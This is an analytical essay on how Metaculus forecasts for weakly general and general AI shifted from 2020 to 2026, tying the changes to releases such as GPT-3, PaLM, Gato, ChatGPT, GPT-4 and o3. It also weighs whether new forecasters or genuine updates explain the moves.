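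It is not clear that many forecasters were thinking about a robot. On 6 December 2026 Metaculus listed twelve "key factors" for the general AI question. As on Aguirre's question, they were about AI progress in general, and none concerned robots, conversations or exams. They included chip exports, a solution to the alignment problem, and the hope that the heads of AI companies would realise they had no reason to race. The page listed both a war over Taiwan and the bursting of an AI bubble as hastening general AI, which is presumably a labelling mistake.

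### Passing the tests without replacing anyone

Critics of the question often say that a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Employees pursue projects for weeks, remember what went wrong last month and pick up new tasks as they arise. The tests don't measure these abilities, and an exam question takes only a minute and an interview problem perhaps an hour. Assembling the model car is a partial exception, because it takes many hours and an early mistake can spoil a later step, but following a manual is much less demanding than running a project.

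The argument came up again in January 2026. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argued that governments should plan around the date at which the chance of AGI reaches 10% rather than 50%, and that this date had already arrived. A commenter objected that the forecasts behind the claim rested on lists of narrow tasks, and that a laboratory might build a system to pass them just for the publicity. Colbourn replied that the single-system rule was meant to prevent this, since a system that could do four such different tasks would be general enough to do many others. The commenter answered that the rule does not restrict training, so a developer could fine-tune one network on exactly these tasks, and it would count as unified without being good at anything else. Colbourn conceded this but said that nobody seemed to be doing it.

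The commenter reads the question's wording correctly, but Colbourn is probably right about what would happen in practice. Companies train large models for general use and would gain little from a system that could only assemble model Ferraris. This shows that a passing system would be broad, but not that it could do a person's job, and the history of the two written tests gives reason for doubt. AI systems cleared the MMLU threshold in 2024, and most knowledge workers still have their jobs. If any of the question's tests indicate something like AGI, they are the long conversation and the robot task.

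A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, resolves as yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the first passing system AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether some fundamental limitation would stop the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it would merely need more computing power and resources. The price implied a 76% chance of yes, but with seven traders and play money, this is little more than the opinion of a few interested people.

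Some people who rely on the Metaculus date accept the criticism. They call the question a mediocre proxy for AGI but use it because they know of no better public forecast and because it shows how much opinion has changed.

### Waiting for a robot

Ånestrand made the opposite complaint, that the date may be too late. An AI that can do every purely intellectual task might arrive while robots are still clumsy, and the question would stay open even though such a system would transform the economy without doing any physical work. On this view, the 2030 date partly reflects the time needed to build better robot hands and collect more data on how objects behave when a robot pushes them, neither of which has much to do with intelligence as most people use the word.

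One answer is that some reasonable definitions of AGI do include manual work. Much human skill is manual, and a machine that cannot assemble a model car from its instructions lacks an ability that many hobbyists have. The phrase about appropriate actuators also means that the test is meant to measure control and understanding, assuming adequate hardware. In practice, control and hardware are hard to separate, because a model can learn to control robotic hands only after someone has built them.

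How much the robotics requirement delays the question also depends on what an earlier, purely intellectual AGI would do. If it could take over robotics research, a robot might assemble the model car within months, and the question would resolve only slightly late. If robots also need factories, spare parts and years of practice in the physical world, the delay could be longer. The October 2025 medians allow for as much as four years between passing the conversation test and meeting all the requirements. Since that gap has other causes too, it is only an upper limit on the delay forecasters expected from the robotics requirement.

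The faults behind these complaints shift the date in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. For somebody who wants to know when AI will be able to do office work, the question leaves out most of what an office requires and adds a task that no office has. When the reader of Jotto999's essay complained that any fixed criteria can miss the point, another user suggested asking several questions from different angles, so that the faults of one matter less. In 2022, Barnett instead kept only the conversation test.

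Colbourn and the commenter eventually discussed a more direct measure: whether an AI can do AI research as well as the best people at the leading companies. The commenter thought that defining such a question would take a lot of careful work. Colbourn worried that the world might already have passed the point of no return by the time anyone could resolve it.

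## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: the forecasts of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, when Aguirre's weakly general AI question was four months old. Barnett's general AI question opened in August, so it has no forecasts from before GPT-3. Later accounts have often missed this, and they give different starting medians.

### Where the medians started

Published accounts put the 2020 forecast at either "around 2050" or "about 2070" (also given as "50 years away").

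The 2050 figure has the best support. The Decoder reports it as the community forecast for weakly general AI in early 2020, when the question had about 20 forecasters, and Metaculus's graph of that question also begins near 2050.

The 50-year figure, which writers usually attach to general AI, probably comes from a chart by the investment firm ARK Invest. *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) put general AI 80 years away before GPT-3 and 50 years away once OpenAI had announced it. The wait then fell to 34 years when Google demonstrated its conversational system LaMDA 2, 18 when ChatGPT launched and 8 when GPT-4 launched. The first two values cannot come from the general AI question, because it did not exist yet. According to a note on the chart, ARK derived some values from forecasts for a weaker benchmark, presumably Aguirre's question. The wait on that question was about 30 years in early 2020, so ARK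 seems to have added another 50 when converting the forecasts.

Later publications have repeated the figure without the note. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the Metaculus estimate fell over four years from 50 years to five, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two numbers to both questions.

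No direct reading of the general AI median from its first months is known, but it can be roughly estimated. In March 2023 a commenter on Leong's (2023) *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the history of that median and fitted a straight line. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year and would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. Extending the line back 5.1 years from that point, to the question's opening, gives a median of 2025.8 + 5.5 × 5.1, or about 2054. The commenter's first version of the fit gives about 2057. The actual median rose through 2021 and then fell steeply, and a straight line fitted to a curve of that shape usually lies above it at both ends. The median in autumn 2020 was probably somewhat earlier than 2054.

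So "around 2050" fits weakly general AI from January 2020 until GPT-3, and probably also general AI from August 2020. "About 2070" fits neither.

### GPT-3 and the drift of 2021

GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. A user typed a few examples of a translation or a sum into the prompt, and the model continued the pattern. Earlier language programs had usually needed separate training for each task, often on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor, GPT-2. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay that argues for early dates, describes the two models as effectively the same design at different sizes. If size alone had produced the new abilities, a company could hope to get more of them by spending more money on larger models.

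By August 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved from 2050 to 2032. GPT-3 is the most likely cause, since no other event that summer was comparable. But the two readings are months apart, and the first came from about 20 people, so a few new forecasters could have moved the median by several years even without GPT-3.

The median was still 2032 in November 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recorded 2036, with an interquartile range from 2029 to 2059, and by October 2021 the median had reached 2047, reversing most of its shift toward earlier dates after GPT-3. The general AI median also drifted later during 2021.

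Greg Colbourn, who had noticed the high and low points, wondered whether users were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4 announcement. The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern Branwen found the drift odd because he thought the research of 2021 had given plenty of evidence that larger models keep improving. The passing of time explains only a little of the drift. If a year without weakly general AI ruled out 3% of the probability in the February forecast, the median should have moved to the date by which that forecast gave a cumulative probability of 51.5%, less than two years later.

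The February curve was so flat after its median that a modest change in opinion could move the median from 2036 to 2047. The curve had 25% of its probability between 2036 and 2059, or about 1.1 percentage points a year if the probability was evenly spread. At that rate, users had to shift only about 12 points of probability from before 2047 to after it.

### April 2022

Three releases came within nine days in the spring of 2022.

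DeepMind published Chinchilla on 29 March 2022. The company had found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher using about the same computing power, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, the exam in Barnett's question. Forecasters in a 2021 contest had expected the best score in June 2023 to be about 63%.

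Google followed on 4 April with PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. It could explain jokes, and it solved many word problems when its prompt included examples with the steps written out. It scored about 85% on WinoGrande, below the 90% that Aguirre's question requires. Two days later OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which made detailed pictures from written descriptions. The pictures were startling, but neither Metaculus question tests image generation.

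The weakly general AI median was October 2042 just before it dropped. The Decoder, in an article published soon after GPT-4 launched in March 2023, gives that figure for "about a year" earlier, which matches the last days before the drop but not the readings from mid-2022. Early in the drop, when the question had 298 forecasters, the median moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week. On 12 April 2022 it was 2036, and Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, attributed the decrease to recent papers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported a median of 2033.

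The next few readings come from a blogger who had begun checking the question more than once a day. According to New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), the median was November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April and 14 June 2032 before 5 p.m. that day. It was 6 February 2032 early the next morning and 30 January 2032 on 21 April. In a little over three weeks, the median had moved almost eleven years earlier.

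Nobody can tell how much of the eleven-year fall in the median was due to each of Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2. Measuring the effect of PaLM alone would require a median that included the reaction to PaLM but not to DALL-E 2, which came only two days later. Forecasters take longer than that to read a paper and return to the site. The combined forecast also responded slowly, because with 298 forecasters it took about 17 new forecasts to move it substantially. More frequent readings would not separate the effects, because someone who revised a forecast on 10 April had seen all three systems and had probably also seen that the median was falling.

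A fall in the median can be attributed to a single release only if the median was recorded shortly before and after that release, with no other important release in between. The fall must also be larger than the median's usual movement over the same number of days. On 19 and 20 April the median moved nine months earlier in under sixteen hours, with no new system to explain it, so a change of less than a year in a day or two is weak evidence that a release had an effect. The attribution is stronger if forecasters explain their revisions, or if the new system did something that the question tests.

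The month in which the general AI median turned is uncertain. Gwern, commenting on Leong's post a year later, looked at the plot and placed the turn in December 2021, before any of the spring releases. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021. He suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, had begun to attract attention around then.

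### Gato

Gato, which DeepMind published on 12 May 2022, is the release most likely to have caused a fall in the forecast by itself. It was a single network that had learned more than 600 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It was small and not especially good at most of these, and its conversation was poor even by the standards of the time. But it combined language with video games in one system, as Aguirre's question requires.

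David Johnston, who had doubted that anyone would build such a system, had forecast weakly general AI for 2034 when the community forecast was 2042. After Gato, he moved his forecast to 2026. His reason concerned the question's published criteria rather than AI in general. He also said that he deferred somewhat to the community, so other forecasters' revisions may have influenced his own.

The median moved about three years earlier, from 30 January 2032 on 21 April to 9 January 2029 on 19 June. These readings are two months apart, but people were already arguing about a second abrupt fall when Jotto999's essay on forecasting track records appeared on 20 May, so much of the change had probably happened by then. Google had demonstrated LaMDA 2 the day before Gato appeared, but a better chatbot was less relevant to forecasters' reasons for expecting later dates.

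The median forecast for general AI fell by more years. The Decoder puts it at mid-2057 just before the spring drop, and ARK's figure of 34 years at the time of LaMDA 2 gives nearly the same date, 2056. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* recorded a median of April 2038 in June 2022, with 239 forecasters, a drop of about 19 years. If ARK took its reading on the day of the LaMDA 2 demonstration, nearly all of the drop came after Gato and almost none in April, but the chart is too coarse to be sure.

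### Whether forecasters overreacted

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called the April fall the sharpest correction in the question's history and doubted that the news justified it. The new systems seemed to him no more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. He could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade, yet forecasters had just halved their estimate of the time remaining. If each such result halved the wait, four more would reduce ten years to less than eight months.

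Alexander suspected that mood was partly responsible. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, an online forum whose users constantly discuss AI risk. At the start of April, the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had posted there that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new information about AI timelines, but it frightened people, including Alexander. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which each person treats the others' alarm as evidence when they are all reacting to the same few people.

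One commenter on Leong's post counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days, an increase of roughly a fifth, and could not tell whether they had thought hard about the papers or followed the crowd. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, asked whether the existing forecasters had changed their minds at all, since people who already expected early dates might have joined. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

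Newcomers alone could have caused the fall in the median. If every forecaster counted equally, none of the original 284 changed their forecasts, and all 70 newcomers put their whole curves on very early dates, the new median would be the date at which the original forecasters' curve reached 38%, because half of the 354 forecasters is 177 and (177 − 70) ÷ 284 is 0.38. In early April the 30% point was around 2030 and the median was 2039, so the 38% point was probably about 2033 or 2034, which would be a fall of five or six years. This is an extreme case, but Metaculus gave new forecasts extra weight, so the newcomers would not have needed to be so extreme.

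Yudkowsky, by contrast, mocked the community on 18 April for moving its forecast five years on evidence that had not moved his own at all. On this view the forecasters had been too slow and should have expected systems like these. When the median fell again in May, he claimed to have correctly predicted that they would have to revise again. One reply pointed out that the AGI medians were so volatile that almost anybody could make such a prediction. Its writer gave probabilities for two changes in the general AI median at some point in the next three years, both of which happened within months: 80% that it would move at least five years earlier, and 85% that it would move at least five years later.

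The disagreement between Alexander and Yudkowsky depends on what forecasters should have believed in March. If 2042 was a reasonable date given what was known then, it is hard to see how three papers could halve the expected wait. If 2042 was already much too late, a large correction was due, and the papers may only have prompted it. The 2021 drift somewhat supports Yudkowsky's side, because the median had been 2032 in 2020 and no obvious bad news had pushed it to 2047. The April fall mostly returned the median to where it had been, which doesn't show that the 2020 forecasts were well founded.

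Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict a future forecast, almost certainly the one for weakly general AI, since the question opened in July 2020, before Barnett's question existed. When it closed on 26 April 2022, its 81 forecasters had a median of May 2035, with an interquartile range from May 2031 to October 2040. The weakly general AI median was then about January 2032. Either these users expected part of the fall to reverse by July, or many of them had not updated their forecasts. The answer was June 2030, earlier than their interquartile range.

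### The summer of 2022 and ChatGPT

The median for weakly general AI did not recover after the spring drop. It was October 2028 in one June reading, with 497 forecasters, then 21 March 2029 on 3 July, and 2028 by 31 October. If panic had caused the drop, the medians should have recovered once people calmed down.

The general AI median did partly recover. It moved from April 2038 in June to 28 June 2036 at one point in July, then to 30 July 2043 in September, and was back to 2040 by the end of October. No AI news from that summer explains the seven-year move to a later date. The question had fewer than half as many forecasters as the other one in June, and its curve stretched much further into the future, so its median was easier to move, and the idea of an overreaction fits it better.

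On 30 June Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. It solved 50% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions on which the previous best score was about 7%. This was among the year's biggest surprises for people who followed benchmarks, and school mathematics is one of Aguirre's four tests. But the median forecast for weakly general AI moved sixteen days later, from 5 March 2029 on 22 June to 21 March 2029 on 3 July. Three days may have been too short for the reaction to appear. Forecasters may also have already expected AI to pass the SAT test, in which case better mathematics would not bring forward the date on which one system passed all four tests.

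Forecasters outside Metaculus still expected much later dates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed on 31 October, the superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 2060 for a system close to the one Barnett describes, and the experts gave 2046. The tournament replaced his model car requirement with Montezuma's Revenge, and Hadshar judged the result harder than weakly general AI but easier than general AI. The superforecasters' median was therefore twenty years later than Metaculus's on what should have been an easier question. Some teams cited recent progress and the shift to earlier forecasts elsewhere as reasons to expect AI sooner, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years.

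ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and made AI a subject of general conversation within days, but the median forecast for weakly general AI changed little. On 31 October the median was 2028, and on 9 December it was 30 October 2027. It had moved two to fourteen months earlier, depending on where in 2028 it had been, and some of that change may have happened before the launch. The blogger at New Savanna, who had looked at the question again to see whether ChatGPT had affected the forecast, concluded that any effect was small.

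ChatGPT was a more convenient and better-behaved version of models that OpenAI already sold to developers, and many Metaculus users had followed those models since GPT-3. Most other people had heard only claims about AI and, as one commenter put it a few months later, could not tell a working system from mere publicity until they could try it themselves.

In another reading, probably from that winter, the forecast for general AI was 2038. A reader quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* asked how there could be eleven years between weakly general and general AI when Metaculus also expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. If "the first AGI" meant the weakly general kind, superintelligence would arrive about a decade before any AI could assemble a model Ferrari, as the general AI question required. Someone replied that others had pointed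 out this inconsistency at least twice, but it had persisted. Each question had its own forecasters, and few of them seem to have checked whether the answers were consistent.

### Comparing the falls

A fall in the median from 2050 to 2040 and one from 2030 to 2028 are more similar than the five-to-one ratio in years suggests. Measured from 2022, the first shortens the wait by 36%, from 28 years to 18, and the second by 25%, from eight years to six. A median eight years away also cannot fall by ten years. The amounts of probability that have to move are closer than the ratio in years, too. On the weakly general AI curve of February 2021, ten years in the flat stretch after the median contained about 11 percentage points, and two years in the steeper stretch before it contained about 7.

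The table therefore gives each change in the weakly general AI median both in years and as a share of the remaining wait. That wait is measured from the date of the second reading to the median date at the first reading.

| Main releases between the readings | Before | After | Change in the median | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2050 (early 2020) | 2032 (August 2020) | 18 years earlier | 60% shorter |
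| Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 | October 2042 (about the end of March 2022) | 30 January 2032 (21 April 2022) | almost 11 years earlier | 52% shorter |
| Gato, LaMDA 2 | 30 January 2032 (21 April 2022) | 9 January 2029 (19 June 2022) | 3 years earlier | 32% shorter |
| Minerva | 5 March 2029 (22 June 2022) | 21 March 2029 (3 July 2022) | 16 days later | less than 1% longer |
| ChatGPT | 2028 (31 October 2022) | 30 October 2027 (9 December 2022) | 2 to 14 months earlier | 3% to 19% shorter |

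The fall around Gato's release was much smaller in years than the one in April, but as a share of the time left until the forecast date, it was more than half as large. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between the two questions. From the end of March to June 2022, the forecast for general AI moved about 19 years earlier and the forecast for weakly general AI about 14, but the time left shrank by 55% for general AI and by 68% for weakly general AI.

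Extrapolating such falls gives different results depending on the starting point. The commenter who fitted a line to the whole history of the general AI median, and got an arrival date of 9 October 2025, tried again with only the forecasts made since the start of 2022. The new line fell by 16 years per calendar year and gave an arrival date of 31 October 2023. Another commenter remarked that the same data could equally show one steep drop in early 2022 and very little change since.

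## From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models: the forecasts of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Ten days later, Leong posted an update that put the median forecast at about mid-2025 for "weak AGI" and around 2033 for AGI. In late 2022, the medians had been October 2027 and 2040.

After that, the medians stopped falling for most of two years. At the start of 2025, the general AI median was within about a year of its March 2023 value, and the weakly general AI median was about a year and a half later than it had been in March 2023.

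### GPT-4

Over the winter, the general AI median moved about seven years earlier and the weakly general AI median a little over two. The remaining wait for weakly general AI halved, while the wait for general AI shrank by about 40%. ARK Invest's chart shows general AI only eight years away when GPT-4 launched, which would mean that both waits roughly halved. ARK's figure and Leong's come from the same fortnight, and rounding may explain part of the difference. A two-year change was also not unusual for a median that had moved seven years later during the summer of 2022.

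Forecasters had good reason to react to GPT-4, because it did better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on several of the tests in the two questions. GPT-4 scored 700 on the SAT's mathematics section, where Aguirre's threshold was 600 and GPT-3.5 had scored 590. On MMLU, where Barnett requires 90%, the score rose from 70% to 86%. GPT-4 could also take images as input, as Aguirre's SAT test requires. It made no progress on the robotics test, which requires a robot to build a model Ferrari.

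Even so, the readings are too far apart in time to attribute the whole fall to GPT-4. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and on 6 March Google presented PaLM-E, a language model that could direct a robot. Either could have led some forecasters to change their forecasts before GPT-4 was released.

Leong found the new dates concerning and wondered whether they were the "fire alarm" for AGI, a signal that makes it respectable to worry in public. Guy Raveh thought the forecasts were no better than a coin toss for judging whether AGI would come in one period or another. Gabriel Mukobi replied that they were rough averages of what informed people believed, useful mainly for showing how those beliefs had changed. A commenter called titotal predicted that AGI would not arrive within ten years, and that an AI bubble would deflate once people saw how badly the technology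 performed where data was scarce or mistakes had serious consequences. Metaculus users themselves gave even odds that general AI would take more than ten years, so the first prediction was less unusual than it sounded.

### Always two years away

The next forecasts come from The Decoder, which reported January 2026 for weakly general AI and October 2031 for general AI. A repost of the article is dated 18 July 2023, so the forecasts are from that day or earlier. They may be from as early as the end of March, because the article's figures for "about a year ago" match the forecasts from the last days before the fall of April 2022. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes a median of 18 October 2025 for weakly general AI on the day the market was created, but does not give that date.

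Readings from 2024 are scarce. On 29 January 2024, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) listed forecasts from markets and forecasting sites, including the general AI question, that put human-level AI between 2031 and 2038. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024) recorded a median of 2032 for the general AI question that May. The forecast on Anthony's question was 11 December 2026 around the turn of 2025 and 14 October 2026 a little later. One reading of the general AI question from about the same time was 1 January 2032, and Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) gives July 2031 for the start of 2025.

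The table sets the years remaining beside each date. It counts the turn of the year as 1 January 2025.

| When read | Weakly general AI | Years remaining | General AI | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 30 October 2027 (9 December) | 4.9 | 2040 (31 October) | 17 to 18 |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | a little over 2 | about 2033 | about 10 |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 | October 2031 | 8.2 to 8.5 |
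| May 2024 | no reading | | 2032 | about 8 |
| Turn of 2025, earlier reading | 11 December 2026 | 1.9 | 1 January 2032 | 7.0 |
| Turn of 2025, later reading | 14 October 2026 | 1.8 | July 2031 | 6.5 |

In March 2023, the median forecast put weakly general AI a little over two years away. Twenty-one months later, it was still just under two years away, because forecasters had moved the date later almost as fast as time passed. They continued to do so, and the latest median on Anthony's question, 3 September 2027, is less than two months from the one recorded just after ChatGPT came out. By contrast, the median date for general AI moved only two or three months between The Decoder's reading and the first one at the turn of 2025, so the expected wait shortened by most of the time that passed.

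A forecast date can move later just because time passes without an announcement, and in one simple case it moves a year later for every year that passes. Suppose a user thinks that in any given year there is a 27% chance that somebody will announce a qualifying system, if nobody has done so already. The chance that the question is still open after *t* years is then 0.73 to the power *t*, which falls to one half at about 2.2 years, so the user's median date is about 2.2 years away. If a year passes with no announcement and the user learns nothing else, the median is still about 2.2 years away, now counted from the new date.

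The community's curve was close to that pattern. With a constant yearly chance, the 25% point comes after 0.42 times the median wait and the 75% point after twice the median wait. For a median 1.9 years away, those points are 0.8 and 3.9 years away. The actual quartiles in the earlier reading at the turn of 2025 were 0.7 and 4.8 years away. No quartiles are available from March 2023, but if the curve had roughly the same shape then, twenty-one months without AI news should have moved the median from mid-2025 to the spring of 2027. The actual median was December 2026, so on that assumption the AI releases of those months had brought the forecast for weakly general AI forward by only a few months, compared with no news.

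The same calculation gives a different result for general AI. At least 17 months passed between The Decoder's reading and the turn of 2025, so without news the median should have moved from October 2031 to 2033. Instead it stayed near the start of 2032, more than a year earlier. Forecasters had apparently seen something in 2023 and 2024 that made general AI look nearer, even though the median date hardly changed.

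The two sets of tests may explain the difference. GPT-4 had already done well on much of Aguirre's list, and a better model did little to speed up the tests that nobody had made the effort to run. Barnett's list, however, still included an exam and a set of programming problems on which each new model visibly improved.

The gap between the two medians also narrowed, from about twelve years in late 2022 to five at the turn of 2025. This reduced an inconsistency with the site's superintelligence forecast that a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leong's post had complained about in March 2023. By October 2024 the site's forecast for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence had grown to 48 months, while the two AGI medians were about 61 months apart. The median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians, so the remaining mismatch of about a year is not a clear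 contradiction.

### o1 and o3

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Its developers train it largely on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that these models suddenly seemed able to do many things that the previous generation had failed at badly. AI companies also hoped that training on checkable problems would make models better at messier work, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. Training models to follow instructions had already carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for.

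No lasting shift is visible in the general AI median after the arrival of o1. The median was 2032 in May 2024 and 1 January 2032 around the end of the year, though it may have moved and come back in between. An October 2024 copy of another Metaculus question, Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, shows that 526 users had made forecasts, giving an 80% chance of such a jump.

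Forecasters who know that they will soon give an earlier date should give it now. But they can consistently expect the date to slip a little later each month over long stretches when nothing decisive happens, then jump earlier when something does, because the small slips and the occasional jump can cancel out on average. The weakly general AI median roughly followed this pattern from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2024, and the general AI median did so afterwards.

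After o3, the general AI median fell quickly. It was 1 January 2032 around the end of 2024 and July 2031 at the start of 2025. Ånestrand recorded it at about mid-2030 on 4 February, and Metaculus showed it at 4 April 2030 on 22 February. It had fallen 21 months in the roughly two months since the end of 2024. The weakly general AI median moved only 58 days between its two readings at the turn of the year.

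OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in the original FrontierMath set, on which earlier models had solved around 2%. Yet the median moved most on the question that requires assembling a model car, which has little to do with mathematical reasoning. Either forecasters expected o3's successors to help solve robotics, or they were responding to AI progress in general. They also had other news to respond to, as the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights, on 20 January 2025, and the heads of several AI companies were talking about AGI within a few years. The first part of the fall, to July 2031, is the most likely to be o3's effect, but it was only six months, a small change for a median this volatile.

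### How the spread changed

On both questions, the late quartile moved much further than the early one. Between the two readings for weakly general AI at the turn of 2025, for example, the early quartile moved nine days earlier, from 10 to 1 September 2025, while the late quartile moved 150 days earlier, from 5 October to 8 May 2029. The interquartile range shrank from 4.1 years to 3.7, but the probability assigned to dates after January 2200 rose from 1.0% to 1.8%. A few forecasters seem to have become more doubtful while most of the others became less so.

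The forecast for general AI moved more. From the end of 2024 to 22 February 2025, the early quartile moved nine and a half months earlier, to 10 October 2026, and the late quartile almost five years earlier, to 18 April 2038. The interquartile range fell from 15.7 years to 11.5. Ånestrand's reading of 4 February was 12.2 years.

Quartiles from 2023 are missing, so the longer comparison has to start from February 2021, when the forecast for weakly general AI had a median of 2036 and quartiles of 2029 and 2059. By the start of 2025, the early quartile had moved three or four years earlier and the late one about thirty. Most of the people who had expected weakly general AI to take until the second half of the century had evidently changed their minds or stopped forecasting.

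Between February 2021 and the turn of 2025, forecasters' uncertainty shrank roughly in proportion to the time they thought was left. The interquartile range narrowed from 30 years to 4.1, while the median wait fell from 15 years to 1.9, so the range was about twice the wait on both dates. For general AI, the ratio was 2.2 both at the end of 2024 and in February 2025.

The lopsided movement follows from this. If every date on the curve moves closer to the present by the same proportion, a date twenty years away moves ten times as far as one two years away. The early quartile also had little room to move, since it was already less than a year away.

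### New systems or new forecasters

Readers had asked whether the April 2022 drop in the forecasts came from existing forecasters changing their minds or from newly excited people joining with much earlier dates. The same question arose about the drop in early 2023, this time with ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the possible reason for a change of mind.

The number of forecasters grew on both questions. Aguirre's had 497 in June 2022, 747 at the time of The Decoder's article, and 1,554 around the turn of 2025. *AI timelines* (Aldred, 2023) included an Our World in Data chart in February 2023 with a count of 315 Metaculus forecasters. This must refer to the general AI question, because Aguirre's already had more. Two years later, 1,499 people had forecast on the general AI question.

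The 250 people who joined Aguirre's question between June 2022 and The Decoder's article probably contributed to the fall, but it is hard to see how they could account for all of it. In December 2022 the median was 4.9 years away. If the curve then had the constant-chance shape described above, it gave about a 30% chance of weakly general AI by mid-2025. If every forecast counted equally and no one else moved, newcomers could have raised that to 50% only if they made up about 29% of all forecasters, or about 213 of 747, and were certain of a date before mid-2025. Nearly all of the 250 would have needed to hold that extreme view and to have joined between December and March, but some had certainly joined in the summer and autumn of 2022. The extra weight on recent forecasts lowers the number needed, but existing users who revise their forecasts get it too.

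The later forecasts are a further problem for the newcomer explanation. Between The Decoder's reading and the turn of 2025, another 807 people forecast on Aguirre's question, more than three times as many as in the previous interval, and its median shifted to a date eleven months later. On the general AI question, about four in five of everyone who had forecast by February 2025 joined after the Our World in Data chart. If newcomers typically forecast much earlier dates, both medians should have kept moving earlier through 2023 and 2024.

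These counts include everybody who has ever made a forecast, so some of the 807 may have tried the slider once and never returned. Old users who were growing more sceptical could also have hidden the effect of excited new ones. The public totals cannot separate the two effects. To do so, Metaculus would have to calculate how the median among users who had forecast before 30 November 2022 moved over the following months.

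Groups with restricted membership are therefore useful for comparison. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in a survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The organisers invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, so an influx of excited amateurs cannot explain that change. An essay co-drafted by the journalist Kelsey Piper similarly concludes, from several kinds of evidence, that machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. This makes it likely that many established Metaculus users were also surprised and revised their forecasts.

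The forecast date still depended heavily on who was answering. Samotsvety, a small team whose members have excellent forecasting records, updated its AGI forecast in January 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, it gave about a 28% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030 and a median around 2043, roughly five years later than Metaculus had for general AI that winter. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were far more sceptical. Hadshar reports that 78 of them answered a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 and put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. ChatGPT was probably already available when most of them answered. Their definition was stricter, since it required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, but the gap is too large for the definition to be the only cause. People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus's AGI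 questions, and those who do are presumably more interested in AI than the average superforecaster and more inclined to expect AGI soon.

The two explanations also overlap. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leong's post objected to the argument that everyone should have foreseen GPT-4 because insiders had known for years what such models could do. The commenter replied that most people had no access to those models, so they were reacting to news only a few months old. Someone who first used a capable chatbot in early 2023 and then signed up to forecast AGI counts as a newcomer in the site's totals, but had also just learned something about AI.

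## Later dates, then earlier ones: the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The shift to earlier dates after o3 did not last. The general AI median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, and by January 2026 it had moved 43 months later, to November 2033. By 6 December 2026 it had moved back to 15 April 2030. The weakly general AI median moved fourteen months later between August 2025 and June 2026, then moved ten months earlier.

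The table gives the dated readings, with the interquartile range in brackets where available. The January 2026 reading is from Wiblin, and the 26 February reading is from a copy of the question on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI risk.

| When read | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | no reading | 4 April 2030 (10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038) |
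| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030), on 18 July | 2033 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030) | no reading |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (13 October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 29 January 2026 | no reading | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | no reading | April 2033 |
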